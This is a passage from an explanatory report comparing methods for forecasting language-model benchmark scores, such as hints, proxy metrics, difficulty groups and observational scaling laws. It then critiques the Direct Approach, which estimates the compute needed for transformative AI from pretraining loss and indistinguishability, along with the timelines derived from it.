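For the post-trained Qwen and Gemma models, the researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking, and tested the result on part of Humanity's Last Exam and on AIME, a mathematics competition. The averaged forecast beat an ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons, but the ordinary curve was easy to beat because scores near zero barely constrain it. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary curve predicted almost 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. The averaged forecast missed by 3.0 points, which is much closer but still a quarter of the true score.

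Some ways of making a test easier add no information. Suppose the program gives the model the right answer with probability H. A model with unhinted accuracy s then scores H + (1 − H) · s, so all models with s = 0 get the same hinted score. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that such hints cannot improve on a forecast from the unhinted scores. A useful hint has to separate models that are close to solving a problem from models that are not.

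The researchers also tried a two-stage forecast based on the loss on GSM8K solutions. When they fitted it only to the small Delphi models, it predicted scores near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, because the data included no higher scores for fitting the S-curve. Adding eleven stronger models from elsewhere fixed the S-curve. The forecasts were still poor because the target was on the steep part of the curve, so the loss forecast now limited their accuracy.

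Hinting requires a verified solution to every question. The researchers used only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they needed questions that a leading model could solve correctly. Very weak models also make poor use of written hints. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation, even when the prompt contained everything except the final answer.

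### Token statistics on expert solutions

Researchers can also give a model a worked solution instead of having it answer the question. The simplest measurement is the model's loss on that solution, but this can fail badly among weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that all scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on the part of Humanity's Last Exam they used. The rank correlation between loss and true score was −0.05, no better than chance. For another seven weak models on AIME, it was 0.33.

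*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* proposes measuring much more than loss. The model reads an expert's solution once, and at each token the program records ten statistics. They include the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, whether it is among the top five, and how uncertain the model is. The program averages each statistic in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens. This produces 80 proxy metrics, each of the form

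proxy = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where m is the statistic at a token and w is the token's weight. Suppose a solution has nine common tokens with a weight of 0.1 and one rare token with a weight of 1. One model fails to predict a common token and another fails to predict the rare one. Both get 90% of the tokens right, but their weighted scores are 95% and 47%. If the rare token is the decisive step in the solution, the weighted score is the better guide to ability.

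The main experiment ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. A simple ranking model learned from results on four benchmarks how to combine the 80 metrics, then ranked the reasoning models on the other two. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the true ranking.

| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
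| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| One proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Three proxy metrics | 0.78 |
| All 80 proxy metrics | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement came from combining several measurements. No single metric was best on every benchmark.

The comparison with loss favors the ranking model. In each trial, the researchers trained the ranking model on the scores of 60% of the models on the four known benchmarks, then tested it on all 18 models, including the ones it had learned from. Loss was not fitted to these scores. A forecaster who has the scores could also rank the models by their average on the four benchmarks, which would be a harder baseline to beat than loss.

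The evidence on forecasting scores comes from one 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers fitted curves to its first 80,000 training steps and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 points with a proxy metric, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. On HellaSwag, predictions from the proxy metric were off by 0.3 points and those from loss by 9.4, but on OpenBookQA predictions from the proxy metric were off by 6.9 and those from compute by almost nothing. The curves seem to have used the final checkpoint's actual proxy value, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. That may be fairly easy, since proxy values extrapolated to four times the training on the six reasoning benchmarks were off by an average of 3% of their range.

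The metrics can also help developers choose training data. On the DataDecide models, one proxy metric correctly predicted the better of two data collections in more than 85% of pairs, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Testing small models directly took about 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. However, the researchers acknowledge that they selected this metric as the best of 80 after seeing the results.

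Patel (2026) argues in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* that a few expert solutions will always be easier to obtain than a full testing environment. This is plausible for tests that need human graders or laboratory work. The expert can be a closed model because the method uses only its text, but the model under test has to be open so that the method can use its probability for every token.

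### Grouping questions by difficulty

As the earlier example with ten-token answers showed, average loss can mislead when some questions are much harder than others. The size of the error depends on how widely the losses vary. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability e^(−L), where L is its loss on the whole answer. If these losses are normally distributed across questions with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

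average accuracy = e^(−μ) · e^(s²/2)

When s is 0.2, the second factor is 1.02, so the average loss gives nearly the right score. When s is 1, the factor is 1.65, and the error is much larger. A forecaster can reduce this error by fitting questions of similar difficulty together.

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, by researchers at ByteDance, does this with the small models' success rates. After sorting the questions into groups, the researchers fit each group with

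accuracy = g + (1 − g) · e^(−a·C^(−b) − c)

C is compute and g is the accuracy of guessing. The constants a and b determine how accuracy rises, and c sets the ceiling, which is g + (1 − g) · e^(−c). The researchers discard groups in which the fit shows little growth or a very low ceiling. This leaves 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 53% in BBH. They forecast accuracy on the remaining questions, then use another fitted curve to convert it to a score for the full benchmark. That curve covers the questions that all the small models fail by assuming that progress on them is tied to progress on the rest.

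The test used eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model used about 27 times as much compute as the largest of the eight. The table shows errors over eight benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty groups plus one outside model | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| Difficulty groups alone | 2.65 | 4.98 |
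| Direct exponential curve from compute | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Two-stage forecast from general loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |

The outside model used to fix the upper part of the last curve was Qwen2-72B, which was almost the same size as the target and had similar scores. Predicting that the target would match Qwen2-72B on every benchmark would have missed by 2.6 points on average. That is as accurate as the difficulty groups alone and twice as accurate as the forecast from loss. A developer training a model stronger than any existing one has no comparable model to use, so the 2.65-point error from the difficulty groups alone is more relevant.

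Loss may have been a poor predictor here because the models did not all follow the same curve relating loss to accuracy. On C-Eval, smaller models scored higher than larger ones at equal training loss, whereas Du and colleagues had found that models of three sizes followed the same curve on that benchmark.

The groups transferred only partly to a different architecture. For a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters, the average error was 3.11 points and the largest, on MBPP, was 8.11. In another test, the researchers gave every model a final stage of training on high-quality data, and the average error was 2.18 points. They did not test models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and the method excludes multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the options' probabilities.

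### A separate curve for every question

The item response model of Truong and colleagues needs no groups, because it compares a model's ability with the difficulty of each question. Suppose an easy question has a difficulty of −1, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and both have a discrimination of 1. A model with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance of answering the easy question correctly and a 12% chance on the hard one. At an ability of 2, the chances are 95% and 50%. The benchmark score is the average of these chances over many questions, so the item response model can fit a score that levels off slowly or rises in stages as ability increases.

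School tests record only right and wrong answers, so estimating the difficulty of questions takes many pupils. Language models also provide probabilities, which contain more information. In a simulation with nearly noise-free probabilities, two test-takers were enough to recover the difficulties of 100 questions, compared with at least 64 when using only right and wrong answers.

They then used 6,612 DataDecide checkpoints. They estimated question difficulties from models trained on five data collections, then forecast which of the other twenty collections would give the best billion-parameter model. With 50 questions per benchmark, the method matched the best conventional forecast on MMLU and both ARC tests and beat it on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. It produced no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or Winogrande. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the questions,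 since a question is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. They also call HellaSwag extremely noisy, but its scores were among the steadiest in Heineman and colleagues' measurements on a larger model, so similarity is the better explanation.

Ability estimates can carry over between tests. A model's ability measured on ARC-Easy, combined with known question difficulties for ARC-Challenge, predicted its progress on the harder test. But question difficulties can only be estimated from models that have already answered the questions, so the method can't forecast scores on a new benchmark. Its main evaluation also measured whether it ranked training data correctly, which gives little information about the size of its errors in points.

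### Many validation losses at once

If a single average loss combines too many kinds of text, a forecaster can measure each kind separately. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, keep the usual S-curve but replace the single loss with a weighted sum:

accuracy = c + a / (1 + e^(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + k_N·L_N + b))

Each L is the loss on one validation set, and each k is a fitted weight, so the prediction for a mathematics benchmark can depend mostly on losses on mathematical text. The researchers needed more than 200 validation sets for an accurate fit. They fitted the weights to 80 checkpoints and tested them on 20 others. They report low errors on all 14 benchmarks.

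This test is fairly easy because the 20 test checkpoints came from the same collection as the other 80. It therefore doesn't measure how well the curve extrapolates to a larger model. With more weights than checkpoints, many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well but may give different predictions for a model unlike those used in the fit.

A second experiment did involve extrapolation. The researchers predicted the weighted sum from model size and data mixture, using sparse models with up to 150 million active parameters. They then chose a mixture for a model with 1.2 billion active parameters and 55 billion in total. The larger model averaged 53.2% (weighted) on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for a mixture designed by hand and 52.6% for the best rival method. The lead over the rival could easily be chance, because HumanEval's 164 questions alone give the weighted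 average a standard error of about 0.6 points. The experiment supports using the method to choose data, but choosing a good mixture doesn't require an accurate score forecast.

Individual token losses contain even more detail, but the network Hu and colleagues built to use them needs data from the first fifth of the target model's training run.

### Inferring abilities from other scores

Outsiders can't measure the loss of a closed model, but they can see its benchmark scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used these scores in place of loss. They collected results for 77 base models from 21 families and applied principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained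 nearly 80% of the variation. Together with a second that emphasized mathematics and code and a third that emphasized programming, it explained about 97%.

The researchers treat these combinations as abilities, S, and link them to compute and to a new task:

S = θ · log C + ν

score on the new task = σ(β · S + α)

The constants θ and ν differ between model families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The constants α and β are the same for every family, so a forecaster can fit them to many developers' models at once. The researchers used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, and they describe the forecast as precise. They also used models weaker than Llama 2 7B to predict several emergent abilities.

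The GPT-4 forecast used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks to predict its other scores, so the model had to exist already. Before training, a forecaster would have to predict S from compute, and a new training recipe can change θ and ν.

An outside test was less favorable. Kearns (2026) fitted the method to public leaderboard results in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The inferred abilities mostly tracked model size and overfitted the observed benchmarks, because principal component analysis does not account for measurement error. Kearns's alternative, in which size affects ability and each score also contains random error, predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately.

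Later work also pools many models but estimates different things. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for differences between model families and correlations between benchmarks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate a score near the top of what models with a given pretraining compute achieve. Using about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, they fitted this boundary to earlier models and checked what share of later models fell below it. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended one. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding the boundary, so forecasts based on it would have been too low.

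### Requirements and independent tests

The table gives one test of each method. The results are not a ranking, because the targets and benchmarks differ.

| Method | What it needs | Extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | A worked solution to every question; for logit mixing, a teacher and logits | 1,000 times the compute | Within 3 points on GSM8K |
| Token statistics | Expert solutions and token probabilities | 18 times the training of one model | 2.4 points on average |
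| Difficulty groups | 100 answers per question from each small model | 27 times the compute | 2.65 points on average without an outside model |
| Item response model | Earlier models' answers to the same questions | To models with 1 billion parameters | Rankings only |
| Many losses | Over 200 validation sets and about 100 checkpoints | 8 times the active parameters | Choice of data mixture only |
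| Shared abilities | Scores of many models on several benchmarks | From below GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | A forecast of agent performance that the researchers call precise |

Outsiders can apply the shared-ability method to closed models. They can also use truncation and masking, which change only the prompt, if they can test several models from one family. The remaining methods mostly suit developers, who have a series of small models of increasing size and can see the probabilities those models output.

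Few tests of these methods are fully independent. Kearns, who did not develop the shared-ability method, tested it as a baseline for a competing model, and most of the other evidence comes from each method's own developers. A method that works in one setting may also not work in another. rBridge, an earlier method that weights the loss on a solution by a stronger model's probabilities, had been the most efficient way to rank training data on DataDecide. But when *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* applied it to the 18 reasoning models, its rank correlation was 0.33, slightly below that of ordinary loss on web text.

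## Estimating human-level work from loss

Even an accurate benchmark forecast only predicts a score on an existing test, and no existing test covers everything a scientist or an engineer does. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to avoid benchmarks by calculating how low a model's pretraining loss must be before an expert can no longer tell its work from a person's, and then how much compute a model needs to reach that loss. Barnett named this method the Direct Approach. It doesn't use a loss-to-accuracy curve, so its estimates depend on whether pretraining loss correctly indicates how hard it is to tell the model's work from a person's.

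### When a judge cannot tell the difference

The approach assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model's mathematics papers had more mistakes than those of human mathematicians, a judge could use the mistakes to tell the two apart. A model whose papers no judge can tell from human ones must therefore be at least as good as the mathematicians. The reverse does not hold, since a Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would make.

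No real model imitates people perfectly, so the method measures how long the imitation lasts. A model's k-performance is the average amount of output that a judge must see before reliably telling the model from a human expert. In Barnett and Besiroglu's chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify a program, one game will rarely be enough, because nearly all games end sooner, so the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster.

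For language, k is a number of tokens, and the forecaster has to choose how many the task requires. Epoch, the institute where both researchers worked, started from the average length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens.

### How quickly the evidence builds up

Let p(x) be the probability that an expert's next token is x, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

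KL = sum over all tokens x of p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x))

Suppose experts would continue a sentence with "increase" 60% of the time and "decrease" 40% of the time, while the model gives each word 50%. The KL divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.020 nats. It is zero only if the model's probabilities match the experts' exactly.

A model's loss on expert text equals the entropy of that text plus the KL divergence between the experts' distribution and the model's. If the irreducible loss in the Hoffmann formula is the true entropy, the reducible loss is the KL divergence per token.

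Now suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text that is equally likely to come from an expert or the model. After each token, the judge adds ln(p(x)/q(x)) to the logarithm of the odds that an expert wrote it. If an expert did, the log odds rise by the KL divergence per token on average. The judge is 90% confident when the odds reach 9 to 1, so

k ≈ ln 9 / KL ≈ 2.20 / KL

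The judge needs about 109 tokens like the one in the example to become 90% confident. The exact average is about 20% lower because the judge sometimes becomes 90% confident of the wrong answer, which Barnett and Besiroglu's full formula takes into account.

Successive tokens in a text depend on each other, so the researchers also assume that language is a stationary and ergodic process, meaning that its statistics stay the same throughout and one long sample represents the whole. With this assumption, evidence still builds up at a constant average rate. They acknowledge that real language doesn't strictly satisfy it.

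Human judges miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that each token moves a human's log odds only 1/s as far as an ideal judge's, where s is the slowdown factor. A judge who notices only a random 1/s of the evidence would be equally slow on average. This gives

k ≈ s · ln 9 / KL

With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.23 nats. An ideal judge would identify the model after about 10 tokens. A human with a slowdown of 10 would need about 100 tokens, and one with a slowdown of 50 would need about 480.

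The researchers propose an experiment to measure s. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% confident that a person or a model had written it. They would earn rewards for being quick and well calibrated, and the researchers would compare their speed with the ideal judge's. Without such data, Epoch polled its own staff, which gave a median of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290.

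As a shortcut, Barnett's blog post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* suggests that someone who thinks Chinchilla reasons coherently over the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50. This makes the method partly circular, because an impression of what one model can do sets the factor used to predict what later models can do.

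### How much compute the target requires

Take a judge with a slowdown of 20 and a task of 60,000 tokens, about the length of eleven average papers. The model needs

KL = 20 · 2.20 / 60,000 ≈ 0.0007 nats per token

Under the 2024 constants, a model trained with roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs has a reducible loss of 0.05 nats, which would have to fall by a factor of 68. When developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, reducible loss is proportional to 1/C^c, where C is training compute and c = αβ/(α + β). Cutting reducible loss by a factor of 68 therefore takes 68^(1/c) times as much compute, which is about 10¹² times as much if c is 0.15 and about 10¹¹ if c is 0.17. Both values are plausible, since the 2022 constants imply 0.15 and the 2024 constants imply 0.18.

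Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* estimates that compute increased by a factor of about 70 from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and by about 70 again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A factor of 10¹² equals between six and seven increases of that size.

The result is very sensitive to k and s because the exponents are small. Doubling the length of the task, or halving the judge's slowdown, halves the permitted KL divergence. Reaching that lower divergence takes about 100 times as much compute if c is 0.15, and about 60 times as much if c is 0.17. Every row of the table starts from a reducible loss of 0.05.

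| Task length k (tokens) | Slowdown s | Required KL (nats) | Extra compute, c = 0.15 | Extra compute, c = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 (one paper) | 53 | 0.021 | 350 times | 170 times |
| 21,000 (median of Epoch's range) | 53 | 0.0055 | 2 × 10⁶ times | 4 × 10⁵ times |
| 60,000 | 20 | 0.0007 | 2 × 10¹² times | 6 × 10¹⁰ times |
| 222,000 (top of Epoch's range) | 10 | 0.0001 | 10¹⁸ times | 8 × 10¹⁵ times |

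A forecaster could defend any of these rows, from a few hundred times today's compute to a billion billion times, depending on the values they assume for two numbers that nobody has measured.

The target also requires a lot of text. With the 2024 constants, a model that reaches 0.0007 nats with the least compute would train on about 3 × 10¹⁸ tokens, some 160,000 times as many as the 20 trillion used by the trillion-parameter model in the report's first table. Barnett expects developers to get around such shortages by generating synthetic text or training on images and video. But the Hoffmann formula describes training on fresh human text, so applying it to these other kinds of data is another assumption.

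### An error of 0.01 nats

The required compute depends only on reducible loss, but the method assumes that the fitted irreducible loss is the true entropy of text. An error of 0.01 nats in the fitted value would be about 14 times the target KL divergence. If the true entropy is 0.01 nats lower than the fitted value, a model on the fitted curve would still have a KL divergence of 0.01 with unlimited compute. A judge with a slowdown of 20 would then identify the model after about 4,400 tokens, and no amount of scaling would raise that to 60,000.

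If the true entropy is 0.01 higher than the fitted value, a model with an apparent reducible loss of 0.05 has an actual reducible loss of 0.04. With c fixed at 0.15, reaching the target then takes about a quarter as much compute. Errors this large are likely. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* lists the 2024 entropy estimate as 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, or 1.89 with a standard error of 0.04 if the fit includes five outliers. The 2022 estimate was 1.69.

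Better data would not remove the whole problem. A critic on LessWrong objected that the irreducible loss is the limit of one architecture and training method, which may differ from the entropy of text. Barnett agreed in the discussion under his post that the two match only if the models could in principle represent the true distribution. He added that limits such as the amount of text a model can process at once give reason to doubt that they could.

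When Convergence Analysis replaced the 2022 constants in an Epoch notebook with the 2024 ones, the median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOPs, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044. By comparison, switching between the two sets of constants changes a benchmark forecast for a trillion-parameter model by a few points of accuracy.

### From compute to dates

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses the compute requirement to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Each simulation draws values for k, s and the scaling constants and calculates the required compute. It then projects spending on the largest training run, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. The simulation dates transformative AI to the first year in which projected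 compute, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeds the requirement.

Epoch adjusts the compute requirement twice before using it. It lowers the probability of small requirements, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOPs had not produced transformative AI. It also multiplies the requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOPs on a logarithmic scale by five sevenths, because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound instead of a best estimate. This second adjustment reduces a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOPs to 10³⁵, a factor of 10,000, but Epoch doesn't derive the five sevenths from data.

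Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested the model with inputs from a 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasting) and 89 experts. Convergence Analysis used a later version of the model, kept Epoch's projections, and varied k and s.

| Inputs | Median year for transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Epoch's defaults, as Hadshar ran them | 2036 |
| Superforecasters' spending and algorithm forecasts | 2065 |
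| Experts' spending and algorithm forecasts | 2052 |
| Epoch's defaults, as Convergence Analysis ran them | 2033 |
| Slowdown of 5 to 100, instead of about 7 to 430 | 2039 |
| Slowdown of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Task ten times as long | 2057 |

Most of the gap between 2036 and 2065 comes from the superforecasters' lower estimates of algorithmic progress and of spending growth, which they put at 6% to 11% a year and Epoch put at 34% to 91%. None of it comes from loss, because Hadshar left the compute requirement unchanged. The superforecasters' inputs now look much too low. *Takeoff speeds update*, which revises a separate model of AI progress, reports that Epoch's newer figures imply about 12-fold annual growth in compute adjusted for better algorithms. At that rate, adjusted compute would grow by a factor of 10¹² in about 11 years, compared with 30 years at the 2.5-fold annual growth assumed in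 the older version of that model.

The tournament's participants gave transformative AI a much lower probability than their own inputs implied. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The direct question defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, so some participants may have expected capable AI without such rapid growth.

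Epoch also warns that the model's output isn't its researchers' overall view. The version now on Epoch's page gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2084. In a 2025 podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu put his own timeline at 2045 or later.

### A sufficient test, but not a necessary one

Because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person, the Direct Approach gives only an upper bound on the compute needed. Readers can easily mistake this bound for a requirement. The sceptic in Dwarkesh Patel's debate-style essay *Will scaling work* says that AI will "need" 10³⁵ FLOPs to write a scientific paper reliably. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett argues that fewer than 10³⁵ FLOPs would probably suffice with 2022 algorithms. His central estimate is 10³² FLOPs with 2023 algorithms,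 give or take three orders of magnitude.

A commenter on the forum version of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* thought even the adjusted distribution was too high, because it assumes that developers will train AI mainly by having it imitate people, which the commenter considered very inefficient. The commenter thought 10,000 times GPT-4's compute was a reasonable guess. Barnett replied that his estimate of 10³² already includes a reduction for this inefficiency, that better algorithms count towards reaching it, and that it is only 2.3 more steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They disagree less about the scaling law than about how far the compute actually needed falls below the bound, which the method can't determine.

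### Average text and hard tasks

Loss on web pages may not show how well a model writes research papers. Another LessWrong commenter noted that average loss can also keep falling because a model learns more text unrelated to science. Barnett agreed that he had no scaling data for better text, but argued that different kinds of text have similar scaling exponents, so a forecaster can correct for harder text by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude to the compute estimate.

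The experiments in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* allow a rough check of this correction. The constant K that links reducible losses on two collections ranged from 0.55 to 1.72. If c is 0.15, this variation in K alone could raise the required compute about 40-fold or lower it about 50-fold. The exponent κ also varied, and over a 68-fold fall in reducible loss its lowest value would add another factor of almost 50. A correction of two orders of magnitude is therefore sensible, but the correction needed could be larger. Also, none of those collections consisted of the long, difficult work that the Direct Approach is about.

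A finished paper also leaves out most of the work behind it. A 5,600-token paper may report a year of failed experiments in one sentence. Commenters argued that the calculation should use the length of the whole research process, that important papers go beyond anything in the training data, and that science requires observing the world as well as reading about it. Barnett answered that he wants to predict when models can reason reliably over long sequences, and that a large effect on science or the economy might not follow immediately. He also pointed out that GPT-3.5 already wrote new poems, so models trained on existing text can still produce something new. This is a fair defence of the loss calculation, but it means the dates for *transformative* AI have much less support.

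### Rare errors

Loss is an average over tokens, so it does not show whether a model makes many tiny errors or a few terrible ones. Suppose a model writes exactly like an expert, except for a 0.07% chance at each token of inserting an absurd word. This raises its loss on expert text by only about 0.0007 nats, so it meets the target for 60,000 tokens and a slowdown of 20. Yet it would insert about 42 absurd words in those 60,000 tokens, and any reader would notice the first one after about 1,400 tokens.

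The formula fails here for two reasons. Loss measures how surprising an expert's text is to the model, whereas a judge notices what is surprising in the model's text, and rare blunders affect what the judge notices much more than they affect loss. The slowdown factor also makes no sense for an error that a person spots immediately. A model with the same loss but only subtle errors might go unnoticed for the full 60,000 tokens.

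*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, raises a related problem. Some systems are nearly indistinguishable from people most of the time but occasionally produce a clear sign, such as a badly drawn hand or an unnatural chess move. One such sign can take the judge far past 90% confidence, but the derivation assumes the judge stops close to 90%. According to the review, this should cause little error, but the absurd words suggest rare signs can matter a great deal once the calculation includes a slow human judge.

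The reviewer also doubted that people are merely slow. A judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it by drawing stronger conclusions from each piece of evidence. People probably also take some evidence to support the wrong conclusion, which a single constant can't represent. The reviewer still called the approach elegant and recommended publishing it.

### The estimate beside the models of 2026

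For a model with a reducible loss of 0.05 nats, the formula gives a k-performance of about 900 tokens with a slowdown of 20, 2,300 with Epoch's median of 53, and 13,000 with a slowdown of 290. If a model could work reliably only at lengths where its output was indistinguishable from human writing, this one would be limited to a few pages of text. But by 2026, coding agents were passing about 80% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which involve many steps in real software projects. By the formula, reliable work over 60,000 tokens at this loss would require a slowdown of about 1,400.

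The leading developers don't publish their losses, so 0.05 is only a plausible value. But it is more likely that models became competent without becoming indistinguishable from people than that the judges are so poor. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for a program that works, whether or not a human would have written it that way. Post-training can therefore make a model both more capable and easier to distinguish from a person, in which case k-performance is no longer a reliable measure of ability.

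This is consistent with the Direct Approach, because an upper bound still holds when the event happens sooner, but it makes the bound less useful. Barnett warned in 2023 that the bound might be so far above the real requirement that the method would be "fairly useless". He also called the method's interpretation of loss "somewhat dubious" and wrote that forecasters might need benchmark data after all.

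Later forecasts of this kind have mostly relied on other evidence. *Takeoff speeds update* lowers its estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOPs, adjusted for better algorithms, on the grounds that current systems could probably already automate 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research. Barnett and Besiroglu contributed to GATE, Epoch's later model of AI and the economy by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), GATE set its compute requirement by estimating the computation needed to train something like a human brain. Barnett had hoped to improve on that older method.

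Forecasters can also measure how long a task a model can complete, instead of inferring it from loss. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take people. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and both families followed the same relationship. The Direct Approach also predicts a linear relationship between the logarithms of compute and task length, but with a small slope. If c is 0.15, ten times the compute makes k only about 1.4 times as long. A measured time horizon needs no slowdown factor or estimate of the entropy of text, but it does need a set of test tasks. Two families of older models are also a narrow basis for extrapolating to work that takes months.
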